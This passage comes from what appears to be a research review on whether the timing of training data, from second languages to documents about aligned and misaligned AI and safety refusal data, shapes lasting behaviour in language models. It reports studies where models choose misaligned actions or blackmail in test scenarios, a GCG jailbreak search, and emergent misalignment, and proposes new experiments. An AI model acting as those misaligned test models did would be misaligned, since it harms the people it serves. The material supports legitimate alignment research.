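prediction error on the second language + *λ* · Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

where *w*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* at the end of first-language training and *F*ᵢ is its Fisher information, the same quantity that Achille and colleagues tracked in image classifiers. A weight with a high *F*ᵢ is costly to move. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it so that the model finished equally good at both languages.

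With the penalty, models kept much of their first language and learned the second one badly, as human adults do. Longer training did not help, because the penalty limited how well they could learn the second language. Preserving the first language at the level of a monolingual model raised the prediction error on the second by roughly 1.5 nats per token, which is a large increase. The experiment shows that a sudden loss of plasticity is enough to produce both human effects, but it is not evidence that language models lose plasticity this way without such a penalty. The numerical strength of a penalty is also a poor guide to its effect. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) used the same *λ* of 20 in a tiny GPT-2, with one run per condition, and the penalty hardly affected the model's internal representations.

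### Other tests of late exposure

A benchmark average could hide a critical period for particular grammatical rules. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the fine-grained rules that psychologists had used to study critical periods in people. Learning patterns varied between rules, but the researchers mostly found no human-like effects, which agrees with Constantinescu and colleagues' results. The one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the few exceptions among many rules reflect real critical periods or chance.

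In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) compared ten onsets for the second language, while Constantinescu and colleagues compared only two. They trained HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts, on Japanese or French speech to children. They then trained ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 120,000, on English for another 120,000 steps each. Models that started English later were as good or better at telling English speech sounds apart. When English came first, the models that had trained on it longest lost the most, the reverse of the human pattern.

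This design fixes the dose and the horizon but lets total training vary, so the models that started the second language latest had trained for almost twice as long as those that started it earliest. Koga and colleagues suggest that training on any language improves the skill they tested. HuBERT also learns from labels that an earlier version of the model generates, and a checkpoint trained for only 5,000 steps probably generated poor ones. Either factor could outweigh a small disadvantage from starting late.

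*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) avoided the learning-rate restart by keeping the rate constant after a warmup. The researchers trained each GPT-2 model on one of 15 first languages and added English at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000. The later English began, the more closely the models' grammatical errors in English depended on how different the first language was. But the last group had only a quarter as many steps with English as the first, so the main sweep can't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of training on less English.

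They removed that confound in a follow-up. Some models trained on the first language alone before English was added, while others trained on the same unequal amounts of the two languages mixed throughout. The researchers then placed a translation in the first language before each English test item. This changed the judgments of the sequentially trained models more, and the difference was largest for changes from right to wrong. Recency can't explain this, because the sequentially trained models had seen less of their first language towards the end of training. Early exclusive exposure can apparently leave an influence that shows only when the prompt triggers it. An evaluator looking for a faded disposition could similarly precede each test question with text that resembles the early value-laden data.

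### A forgotten language in a speech model

Some adoptees who have forgotten their birth language relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, asked whether an artificial network would do the same. They trained speech recognition models with 109 million weights on German, French or English. In most experiments, they abruptly switched the training language to another of the three after 8,400 updates, well before the models had finished learning.

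When models switched from German to French training, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. Accuracy was 25.4% when the audio was replaced with shuffled input, so the models were effectively predicting from the preceding text alone. Their final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. As in the text experiments, starting the second language late did no lasting harm to accuracy in that language.

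The German score depends on how the researchers measured it. They connected the model's changing encoder, the part that processes sound, to a decoder saved from before the switch. The encoder may have kept some information about German in a form that the old decoder could no longer use.

The encoder did retain traces of German after the switch to French. A simple classifier identified German speech sounds more accurately from the first eight of its twelve layers than from those of a French-only model, and the advantage was largest in the first four. Those four layers also stayed closer to a German-only model in how they organised German recordings, and the resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates. But models that had switched from English to French showed nearly as much resemblance, so part of the trace reflects what German and English have in common.

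The researchers trained the models on German and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. Models that had once known German needed 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had gone from English to French. The second comparison is more informative because it removes the general benefit of having learned another language first. When the researchers swapped layers between models with and without early German, swapping the first four reduced the advantage most.

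The learning rate rose for the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. The first language therefore came during the warmup, when updates were smaller than later, and there was no cooldown that could have preserved what the model had learned from it. This rules out the most obvious explanations based on the learning-rate schedule. However, no model was trained on German for 8,400 updates in the middle of its French training instead of at the start, so the experiment can't show that early exposure has a stronger lasting effect than later exposure. By the definitions used here, it demonstrates a lasting effect but not a critical or sensitive period.

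### Measuring savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect, called savings, in 1885: people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. If *N*₀ is the number of training steps that a model without the early exposure needs to reach some threshold, and *N* is the number that the exposed model needs, then

savings = (*N*₀ − *N*) / *N*₀

The same measure could detect a disposition that has disappeared from a model's behaviour. Suppose that early in pretraining, model A trained on refusals of harmful requests, model B on refusals of off-topic questions, and model C on neutral text. After long ordinary training, all three comply with 90% of harmful requests, so a behavioural test shows no difference between them. An experimenter then fine-tunes each model on the same examples of refusal and tests it every 100 steps until its attack success rate is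 20% or lower. Model A's rate is 24% after 800 steps and 14% after 900, so by interpolation it reaches 20% at step 840.

| Model | Early data | Steps to reach 20% | Savings over model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusals of harmful requests | 840 | 16% |
| B | Refusals of off-topic questions | 960 | 4% |
| C | Neutral text | 1,000 | None |

Model B shows that practice in refusing anything accounts for a small part of the saving. Model A's saving relative to B is (960 − 840) / 960, or 12.5%, which comes from the content of the early data.

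To use savings in a timing sweep, the experimenter would give each model the same dose of refusals starting at a different point in pretraining, train each for the same amount afterward, and compare their savings scores. A higher score for early exposure would be evidence of at least a sensitive period, even if every model had stopped refusing by the end of pretraining.

The score can mislead if the models start relearning from different levels, because a remnant of the old behaviour will count as faster learning. A model may also learn everything faster, so the experimenter should time how quickly it learns an unrelated disposition. The score depends on the threshold too, and the fine-tuning must be slow enough to measure. If every model learned to refuse within 20 steps, a saving of 14% would be about three steps, which might be hard to tell from noise even after several runs with different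 random seeds.

A developer who wants a model to refuse by default also gains little from early training that only shortens later fine-tuning by a seventh. Measuring this saving matters more for unwanted dispositions, because a model that seems to have lost one may be easier to push back into it.

Constantinescu and colleagues may have seen a hint of savings (faster relearning of something once known), but they did not test for it. After models lost English, their GLUE scores fell less than their BLiMP scores. The researchers attribute this to GLUE's fine-tuning, which lets a model learn from English again. It is unclear whether the models relearned English faster than new learners would have, because every model in that experiment had started with English.

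### Experience alone as the null hypothesis

The two main studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Constantinescu and colleagues say their results contradict the view that statistical learning inevitably leads to critical-period effects. Plantinga and colleagues argue that ordinary learning can produce these effects without a biological timetable, and that this explanation should be the null hypothesis. Scientists who attribute an effect to brain maturation would then have to show that it is larger than learning alone produces.

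These claims are compatible, because an effect can be possible without being inevitable. In both studies, a model's behaviour stopped showing its first language, and the model learned the second one well despite the delay. Plantinga and colleagues found a lasting trace in the internal layers and in relearning speed, which Constantinescu and colleagues did not examine. Neither result settles what happens in people. Plantinga and colleagues say that theirs limits what a biological account has to explain but does not eliminate a role for biology.

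Their proposal is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it concerns only the cause of an effect that someone has already found. An experiment on dispositions has to start with a simpler null hypothesis, that timing makes no difference when dose, horizon and learning rate are equal. Researchers need to ask about the cause only if they can reject that hypothesis. A language model has no biological timetable, but its developers impose one through the learning-rate schedule. If an effect disappears under a constant learning rate, the schedule caused it, and developers could remove the effect by changing the schedule. If the effect remains, the order of the data is the more likely cause, and developers would have to move the value-laden text to a different point in training.

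### From grammar to dispositions

The null result for grammar gives some reason to expect that value-laden data can work as well late in training as early. The models were transformers that learned by predicting text, and BLiMP resembles the log-probability tests that Minder and colleagues used for value choices. If several billion tokens of German don't stop a model from learning English, it is not obvious why ordinary web text should stop it from learning to refuse.

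But a second language is unusually easy to learn late. Almost every English sentence contains evidence about English grammar, and English made up half of these models' training text, a far larger share than value-laden data could plausibly have in a real pretraining run. Two grammars also need not conflict, because the words show which one applies. Experiments on a second language therefore do not test competition between rival responses to the same words, such as complying with a harmful request and refusing it.

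The speech results suggest a different prediction about persistence. Plantinga and colleagues propose that early learning lasts when later learning builds on it, as word recognition builds on sound processing, and that a network can revise higher-level knowledge more easily. They expect early learning of grammar to persist less than early learning of sounds, though they did not test this. Korean adoptees in Sweden fit this pattern. They had an advantage in Korean sounds but did worse on Korean grammar than Swedes who were not adopted. If refusing is also high-level, as the comparison with shuffled labels suggested, early value-laden data should have little lasting effect once exposure stops. The prediction would fail if later training came to build on the disposition, for example if a model learned early to represent AI systems as honest and then used that representation to interpret all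 later text about them.

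## Changing behaviour-shaping documents late in pretraining

Models that began a second language late still learned it well and soon stopped showing knowledge of the first. Their behaviour might be just as easy to correct late in training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested this for gender bias by editing only the last part of the training text.

### Swapping pronouns at the end of training

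Pythia is a family of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, and Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints of each model and tools for reconstructing every batch. An experimenter can therefore edit one stretch of the text and rerun training from that point with everything else unchanged.

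Biderman and colleagues took models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters back to the point where 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, remained. They replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones and resumed training. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried a longer swap, over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. They then measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias, which links pronouns to occupations, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped pronoun. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence in a pair.

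Every retrained model made stereotyped choices less often on WinoBias, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before retraining. These scores fluctuated a lot during training, and the researchers left open whether the bias itself was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The swap had a marginal effect on scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

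A late correction that works is evidence against an early critical period in the strict sense. The largest model trained on text with the usual pronouns for the first 93% of its training, and training on swapped pronouns for the last 7% reversed its preference. The version of the training text used here has only 207 billion tokens, so by the time of the swap the models were on their second pass through it and had already trained on every document with its original pronouns.

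A sensitive period remains possible, because nobody swapped the pronouns in the first 7% of training and then restored them. Comparing the two swaps in the 1.4-billion-parameter model can't show whether timing mattered, since the earlier swap was also three times as long. The models were also tested at the end of the swap, so the new preference might have faded if training had continued with the original pronouns. And because the swap made feminine pronouns more common overall, some of the change may be a general preference for "she" that left the link between gender and occupation partly intact.

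In another experiment from the same paper, Biderman and colleagues gave their 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of passages from its training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly over training, so verbatim memory did not favour recent text. A disposition draws on many documents at once and may behave differently, as the next study suggests.

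### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave when a prompt casts it as an AI. They based 2,671 of their 4,174 test scenarios on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and generated thousands of documents for each of these scenarios. In each document, an AI faces a similar situation and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, with an explanation of why it rejected the other. Formats include news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect generalises.

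In the main comparison, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 45% of the first group of scenarios. Adding documents about aligned AI throughout training, at about 1% of tokens, reduced this to 9%, while removing most text about AI reduced it only to 31%. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%. On the textbook scenarios, the aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, and the misaligned documents left it at 40%.

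Tice and colleagues then varied when they introduced the documents. Some models received them only during midtraining, the last 9% of the run. Others finished midtraining without them and then trained on one billion extra tokens, half from the documents and half repeated from midtraining. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the first group of scenarios, before and after post-training.

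| When the documents arrived | Dose in tokens | Aligned documents, before | Aligned documents, after | Misaligned documents, before | Misaligned documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra final billion | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

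Before post-training, later documents had larger effects in both directions, even at one-eleventh of the dose. The final stage lowered the rate from 45% to below 1% in one billion tokens, which is roughly 240 weight updates at about 4.2 million tokens per batch. This could not have happened if an early critical period had closed permanently.

The late advantage is harder to interpret because the documents' concentration changed along with their timing. They made up half of the text in the final stage, compared with about 1% in the other stages. Every exposure also continued to the end of base-model training, so the experiment compares early and late starts but does not test how much of an early exposure's effect remains after the exposure stops.

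Small late updates cannot have hidden an early advantage. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and fell to 0.000012, but the researchers raised it to 0.000225 for midtraining and again for the extra billion tokens, much as Pawlak did for image classifiers. The result might be weaker if the model saw the same documents at the end of a single schedule with a falling learning rate.

### What post-training left

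Post-training reduced most of the differences. It is also the only later training in this comparison over which their persistence can be measured. Its safety examples mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents concern deception and power-seeking by an AI, so post-training repeated little of what the aligned documents taught.

Including the documents throughout training had lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points, and 21.7 points (61%) of that reduction remained after post-training. The share that remained was 28% when the documents were added only in midtraining and 45% when they were added in an extra final billion tokens. These shares are approximate because the prompts differed somewhat between the two tests. More of the effect may have lasted with documents throughout training because they started early, or because there were eleven times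 as many of them. If timing alone determined persistence, with earlier documents having more lasting effects, the share for midtraining should have been larger than the share for the final billion tokens, but it was smaller.

The final rates of 13.2% and 15.2% are too close to rank. Their standard errors, which come from eight ways of presenting each question, are 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the 2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.7. Each condition also had a single training run, and the models with documents throughout were trained on their web text in a different order. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on web text without AI discourse, the order of the two rates reversed, with 15.6% for documents throughout and 11.9% for the extra final billion.

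Late exposure to the misaligned documents left the post-trained models more misaligned than the control, as one would expect. Surprisingly, exposure throughout training left the model less misaligned than the control, at 26.9% against 34.9%. The researchers suggest that longer exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can target more easily. Exposure throughout training also involved more documents, so it is unclear whether the early start or the larger number of documents was responsible.

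This model's misalignment rate also fell substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup to explain the fall. Midtraining introduced multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, so the model may have become better at taking the test. But the other models were trained on the same questions and did not change in the same way. Testing only at the end of training would have missed this fall, so it is worth testing each model at many checkpoints.

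### Larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions, with no safety training. They still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, though the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. On seven chat tests, both models trained on the documents did as well as the control or better. They differed clearly from each other on only two tests, and on one of those the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. Average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent.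 The documents' content therefore largely affected only questions that resembled the documents, which falls short of a disposition that holds across many situations. OpenAI did not try inserting the documents earlier, but suggests that doing so might shape behaviour more lastingly.

A study led by Desiree Cho found effects beyond multiple-choice tests, in a still larger model. *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, from the University of Oxford, describes the study's aim as moving these principles from the end of training into midtraining. Cho and colleagues generated documents from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, and used them to midtrain a model with 120 billion weights. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the resulting models did so about 18 percentage points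 less often than a control. The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning and after further training on arithmetic problems. The early advantage disappeared in scenarios that put pressure on the model during the conversation.

The researchers also varied the order of the documents. They grouped 40 values from the constitution into four clusters and measured how similar each cluster was to the others. Some models trained on the most central cluster first and the most peripheral last, while others trained on all four mixed evenly. Both groups saw the same documents in the same amount. Order had no effect on most tests and only a temporary effect on others.

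The comparison is well matched, but it is a weak test for a critical period. The whole exposure lies within midtraining, so a window that closed earlier in pretraining would affect both orders equally. The clusters were also very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the most central had an average similarity of 0.63 to the other values and the most peripheral 0.58, so training on one cluster already taught the model something about the next. The average scores could also hide an effect. To see whether the position of honesty documents matters, one would compare the honesty score alone between a run with those documents first and a run with them last. Cho and colleagues are also cautious about the null result.

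### Misaligned documents that disappear

None of these experiments tested behaviour with the design Achille and colleagues used for vision. That would require training a model on misaligned documents early, removing them, and then training it for a fixed time on clean text. Tice and colleagues list all their models in an appendix, and every model that received misaligned documents kept receiving them until the base model was finished, so the only clean training that followed was post-training.

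*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. In one of its models, the share of misaligned data fell from 80% at the start of pretraining to 5% by the end. Another model had the reverse schedule, and others stayed at 80% or 5% throughout. Fine-tuning then suppressed misaligned sentences in all the models' free writing, but the models still differed on prompts meant to elicit misalignment. On those prompts, the model whose data had improved remained about as misaligned as the one that stayed at 80%, while the model whose data had deteriorated did about as well as the one that stayed at 5%.

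A recency effect would predict the opposite. If the two changing schedules mirror each other, they contain equal amounts of misaligned data, so the amount can't explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence so far that early data can matter more than late data for a disposition, and it conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, who changed a disposition easily late in training. However, shares of 80% are far larger than the 1% in the Tice experiment, and may affect what the model learns about text in general. The misaligned data also never disappeared, so it kept reinforcing the disposition until the end of training. And if the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, the early data produced larger updates.

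The missing experiment should test misleading data and withheld data separately. Training image networks on blurred photographs did more lasting damage than training them on pure noise, and a model that has learned that AI systems deceive people may likewise be harder to correct than one that has learned nothing about AI systems. A workable design could apply each condition for 50 billion tokens, starting at the beginning of training in one run, after 150 billion tokens in another and after 300 billion in a third. Each run would then continue for another 200 billion tokens before the final test.

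| | Misleading version | Withheld version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the window | Filtered web text | Filtered web text with 1% aligned documents |
| During the window | 1% misaligned documents | 1% neutral documents |
| Next 200 billion tokens | Filtered web text only | 1.25% aligned documents |
| Control | Neutral documents in the window | Same documents, but aligned ones in the window too |

Filtered web text is ordinary text from which AI discourse has been removed with a blocklist like that of Tice and colleagues. Without the filter, "clean" training would still include natural stories about dangerous AI, so the model's exposure to misaligned examples would never fully stop. Neutral documents match the others in format and length, but they describe AI systems doing tasks that involve no moral choice, such as translating letters or planning delivery routes. They ensure that the models differ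 in what they learn about AI conduct and not merely in how much synthetic text they train on. The misaligned and aligned documents should describe specific dilemmas, since Tice and colleagues found that general stories about kind AI companions had much less effect.

The misleading version uses a dose of 500 million tokens, which is 1% of 50 billion. This matches the dose of misaligned documents in Tice and colleagues' midtraining, which raised the misalignment rate by 22.5 points, so a late window should have an effect large enough to track. All the runs can branch from one long run at a constant learning rate, much as Biderman and colleagues restarted Pythia from its checkpoints. The runs end after 250, 400 and 550 billion tokens, so each needs its own control of equal length.

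Testing each model when the documents stop, and again 10, 50 and 200 billion tokens later, separates how much it learned from how long the effect lasts. Suppose the early and late windows each raise misalignment by 20 points, but after 200 billion clean tokens 8 points remain from the early window and 2 from the late one. The early effect has kept 40% of its size and the late effect 10%, which is what a sensitive or critical period predicts. If the early window instead raises misalignment by only 5 points and 2 remain, the share is still 40%, but the model may have been too weak that early in training to learn much from the documents.

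A lasting effect would not show that the damage is irreparable, because filtered text does not correct misaligned choices the way sharp photographs corrected the network trained on blurred ones. The closest equivalent is a second stage in which every model trains on equal amounts of aligned documents until its score matches that of a control receiving the same documents. The window is sensitive if the models with the early window need more documents to catch up, and it may be critical if they stop improving before they do.

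The withheld version can be designed so that the models differ only in the order of their training documents. If the window covers the first 50 billion of 250 billion tokens, the control trains on aligned documents at 1% throughout, for a total of 2.5 billion tokens. The deprived model gets the same 2.5 billion tokens after the window, at 1.25% of the remaining 200 billion. Neutral documents fill the gaps, so both models have trained on exactly the same documents by the end. The deprived model trains on the aligned documents later on average, so recency favours it. If it is still more misaligned than the control, early exposure had an effect that the same documents could not have later.

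Later gaps are harder to interpret, because a model that has already trained on 3 billion tokens of aligned documents may lose nothing by missing another half billion. A late gap would then be harmless because of what the model had already learned, not because a window had closed. To check, an experimenter can withhold all aligned documents for the first 350 billion tokens and then give the model the same 2.5 billion over the next 200 billion. This model and the one deprived for only 50 billion tokens would receive equal doses at equal concentrations and would differ only in how much else they had learned beforehand.

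The tests should include more than questions with two answer options. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, the early data left almost no trace in free writing and showed up only under eliciting prompts. Early data could also have a hidden effect on how readily misalignment spreads after narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave in one narrow area of an artificial dataset and measured how far this carried over to others. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from about 7% to 15%, but on the easiest it made little difference. Those examples stayed in the mixture until fine-tuning began. Running the same test after 200 billion clean tokens would show whether early misaligned documents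 leave a model easier to misalign even when its ordinary answers match those of the control.

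## Starting safety data at four points in pretraining

Tice and colleagues compared documents spread throughout training with documents added near the end. An experimenter needs several starting points to find out whether it matters when the data is introduced between those extremes. Sam and colleagues tested this for refusals by training models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced a package of safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, which they label 100%. Each model trained only on text rated as safe until the package started.

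### Rewritten text, refusals and warning tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the package for SafeLM, the model that refused a third of benign prompts in Minder and colleagues' comparison. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, using both a language model that followed a rubric and a smaller classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples. They gave each text the higher of its two scores because they would rather flag some harmless text than miss harmful text.

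They then had a language model rewrite harmful passages so that the new text kept the facts and explained the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They used twelve prompts to produce different formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and the rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

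Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful passages, those with scores of 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. To vary the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also turned the dialogues into educational articles so the same moral lessons appeared outside conversation.

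The last part of the package is a warning tag, a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". It appears at random inside harmful passages, with a 5% chance at each position, so a passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 tags. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token.

Maini and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% by using the whole package from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues asked whether the package had to be used from the start. They also trained models on the rewritten text and refusals without the tags.

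### Decoding with the tag

The refusals show a model what to do, but the tags only mark what is harmful. To turn the tags into safer behaviour, the researchers changed the decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Their standard method was top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten likeliest. The alternative, SafeBeam, develops ten partial answers in parallel. For a request *x* and a partial answer *y*, it reads off the probability that the model would print the tag next:

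*r*(*y*) = *p*(tag | *x*, *y*)

It then discards the half of the partial answers with the highest *r* and continues from the rest. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. The tag has a probability of 20% after a partial answer that begins with a list of burglary tools, and 0.5% after one that recommends a locksmith. SafeBeam is likely to drop the first.

Top-k sampling shows how a model tends to act when nobody intervenes, which is close to a disposition, while SafeBeam shows how well a developer can steer the model using its own recognition of harm. A model that recognises harmful requests but usually complies with them could still do well under SafeBeam.

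### Results at each stage of training

Sam and colleagues first tested the base models by asking them to continue harmful text. They then trained every model on the same set of ordinary conversations and safety examples and tested it on four benchmarks of harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned the models for one pass on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and repeated the safety tests. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, as it is here.

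They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. They ran the search for 500 steps on each model to find a string that made it more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

The researchers plotted the attack success rates, and the top of each plot's scale gives a rough idea of their size.

| Test | Top of the scale | Safest start with top-k | Safest start with SafeBeam |
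|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 6% | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 60% | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| GCG attack | 60% | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to start therefore depends on the decoding method. On the first three tests, introducing the package at the beginning of training works best with SafeBeam, while waiting until 20% of training is over, or perhaps later, works best with ordinary sampling. This is probably because SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the tag, and the models that started at 0% had the most practice at predicting it.

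With ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the package was the least safe of the four, so removing harmful text was not enough. Even the model given the package from 60% of the way through pretraining was safer. The late start's advantage over no package is evidence that the package works, but it doesn't show that timing matters.

Instruction tuning brought all the rates down to a few percent, which left little room for differences between starting times. The differences became much clearer after the maths fine-tuning. Under ordinary sampling, the 60% start was among the safest before this fine-tuning, but the 0% and 20% starts did better afterwards. This is the best evidence in the study that early exposure makes refusals more durable. However, an earlier start also means a larger dose of safety data, so the effect could come from either timing or dose, as in Tice and colleagues'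 results.

The GCG results do not fit the pattern of the other SafeBeam tests. Under attack, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much safer than the one that started at 0%, which surprised the researchers. The search optimized only for making "Sure" more likely, not for making the tag less likely, so it wasn't designed to defeat SafeBeam. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could optimize for both, and the starting times might then rank differently.

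To check for excessive refusals, Sam and colleagues gave the models harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. With ordinary sampling, models that started safety data earlier complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful. Excessive refusals therefore can't explain the results under ordinary sampling, though they may account for a little of SafeBeam's advantage with an early start.

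### Linear probes

The researchers also tested whether timing affected the models' internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this activity whether a text was harmful. They trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 harmful web texts and measured its AUC on new ones. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful text as more harmful than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

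Earlier starts gave higher scores, especially with tags, where starting at 0% was best, but the differences are small. In the last layer of the base models, all scores fall between about 0.785 and 0.815, including those of the model that never received the package. After instruction tuning, they fall between about 0.79 and 0.825. So even a model trained only on safe text can separate harmful from safe text almost as well as the others.

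The probes also favour the tagged models. The probes' labels come from the same kind of safety scoring that determined which passages received tags, so learning to predict the tag helps train a model for the probe's task. More training with the tag could therefore raise the probe score even if early training has no special role. The probe scores fit the SafeBeam results well, since both depend on recognising harm, but they are weak evidence of when a model best learns to refuse.

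### What else changes with the starting time

The package always ran to the end of pretraining, so changing when it started also changed the dose. The January 2026 version of the study nevertheless describes the underlying data as fixed, with only the timing varied. If the package makes up a constant share of the text once it begins, the doses are as follows.

| Start | Tokens of safe text before the package | Tokens of training with the package | Dose relative to a start at 0% |
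|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion | 100% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 80% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 40% |
| 100% | 600 billion | None | None |

For example, if safety data made up a tenth of the text, the three models that received it would have trained on 60, 48 and 24 billion tokens of it. The model that started earliest would have trained on two and a half times as much safety data as the one that started at 60%.

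The design also can't show whether the effects of exposure last through further pretraining, because no model went back to ordinary text after the package. The maths fine-tuning is the only later training without safety data, and it is short. Learning-rate decay is less of a concern than in many other designs, because Sam and colleagues reused the schedule from *SmolLM2* (2025). That schedule lowers the rate only over the last 10% of training, when all three models were receiving the package.

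Delaying the package also lengthens the phase of filtered training before it. A model that starts at 20% first trains on 120 billion tokens without harmful passages, while a model that starts at 0% trains on harmful topics from the beginning, in rewritten or tagged form. The 20% start may have produced good results because a model learns to refuse more easily once it knows the language, or because a long stretch of safe text is useful in itself.

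The sweep cannot separate these explanations because none of its models trained first on ordinary web text, including its harmful passages, and received the package later. That combination is also the closest to current practice, in which models train on such text and learn to refuse afterwards.

A tagged passage still contains the harmful text, so adding tags also adds text that the filtered phase left out. With the full package, the starting time therefore determines when the model first trains on explicit refusals, tags and harmful text. The models without tags are a cleaner test of refusals, though their safety data still combines refusals with rewritten passages about harmful subjects.

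### Five samples from one model

In the plots for ordinary sampling, a shaded band around each result shows the standard deviation over "5 seeds". The researchers write in their appendix that they averaged the results over five samples, meaning five sets of answers from a model, rather than over five models pretrained for each starting time. They also call the SafeBeam results deterministic, but five separately trained models would each give somewhat different answers.

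The result for each starting time therefore appears to come from one pretraining run. This is understandable, because a single run took 32 Nvidia H100 processors six or seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Five runs for each of the four starting times would have taken about 100,000 processor-hours.

The bands show how much the score changes when the same model answers again, not how much it would change if someone repeated the training with different initial weights or a different order of text. Even if the band around the result for 20% is narrow, a second model trained the same way might do no better than the model that started at 0%. This matters most for the instruction-tuned models, whose rates are so low that a difference of one or two points between runs could change which start looks best. The band around the probe scores has a similar limitation. Its caption mentions five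 training runs, but the appendix describes five seeds for the probe experiment, in which researchers train a small classifier on the activity of an existing model.

### The reply about dose

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Sam and colleagues reply to the objection about dose by pointing out that a larger dose did not always make a model safer. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that started safety data at 60% of pretraining was safer than the one that started at 0%, with about 40% of the dose. If safety depended only on dose and always increased with it, the 0% start would have given the best result on every test, followed by 20%, 60% and 100%.

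This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, provided that the differences are larger than the variation between training runs. It doesn't show that timing caused them. Two influences that have nothing to do with timing could together favour a start in the middle. Suppose that the package lowers the attack success rate with diminishing returns, and that every 120 billion tokens of safe text lowers it by another 2 points, whenever they come. With invented numbers, the reductions might be:

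| Start | From the package | From safe text | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 19 points | 2 points | 21 points |
| 60% | 16 points | 6 points | 22 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |

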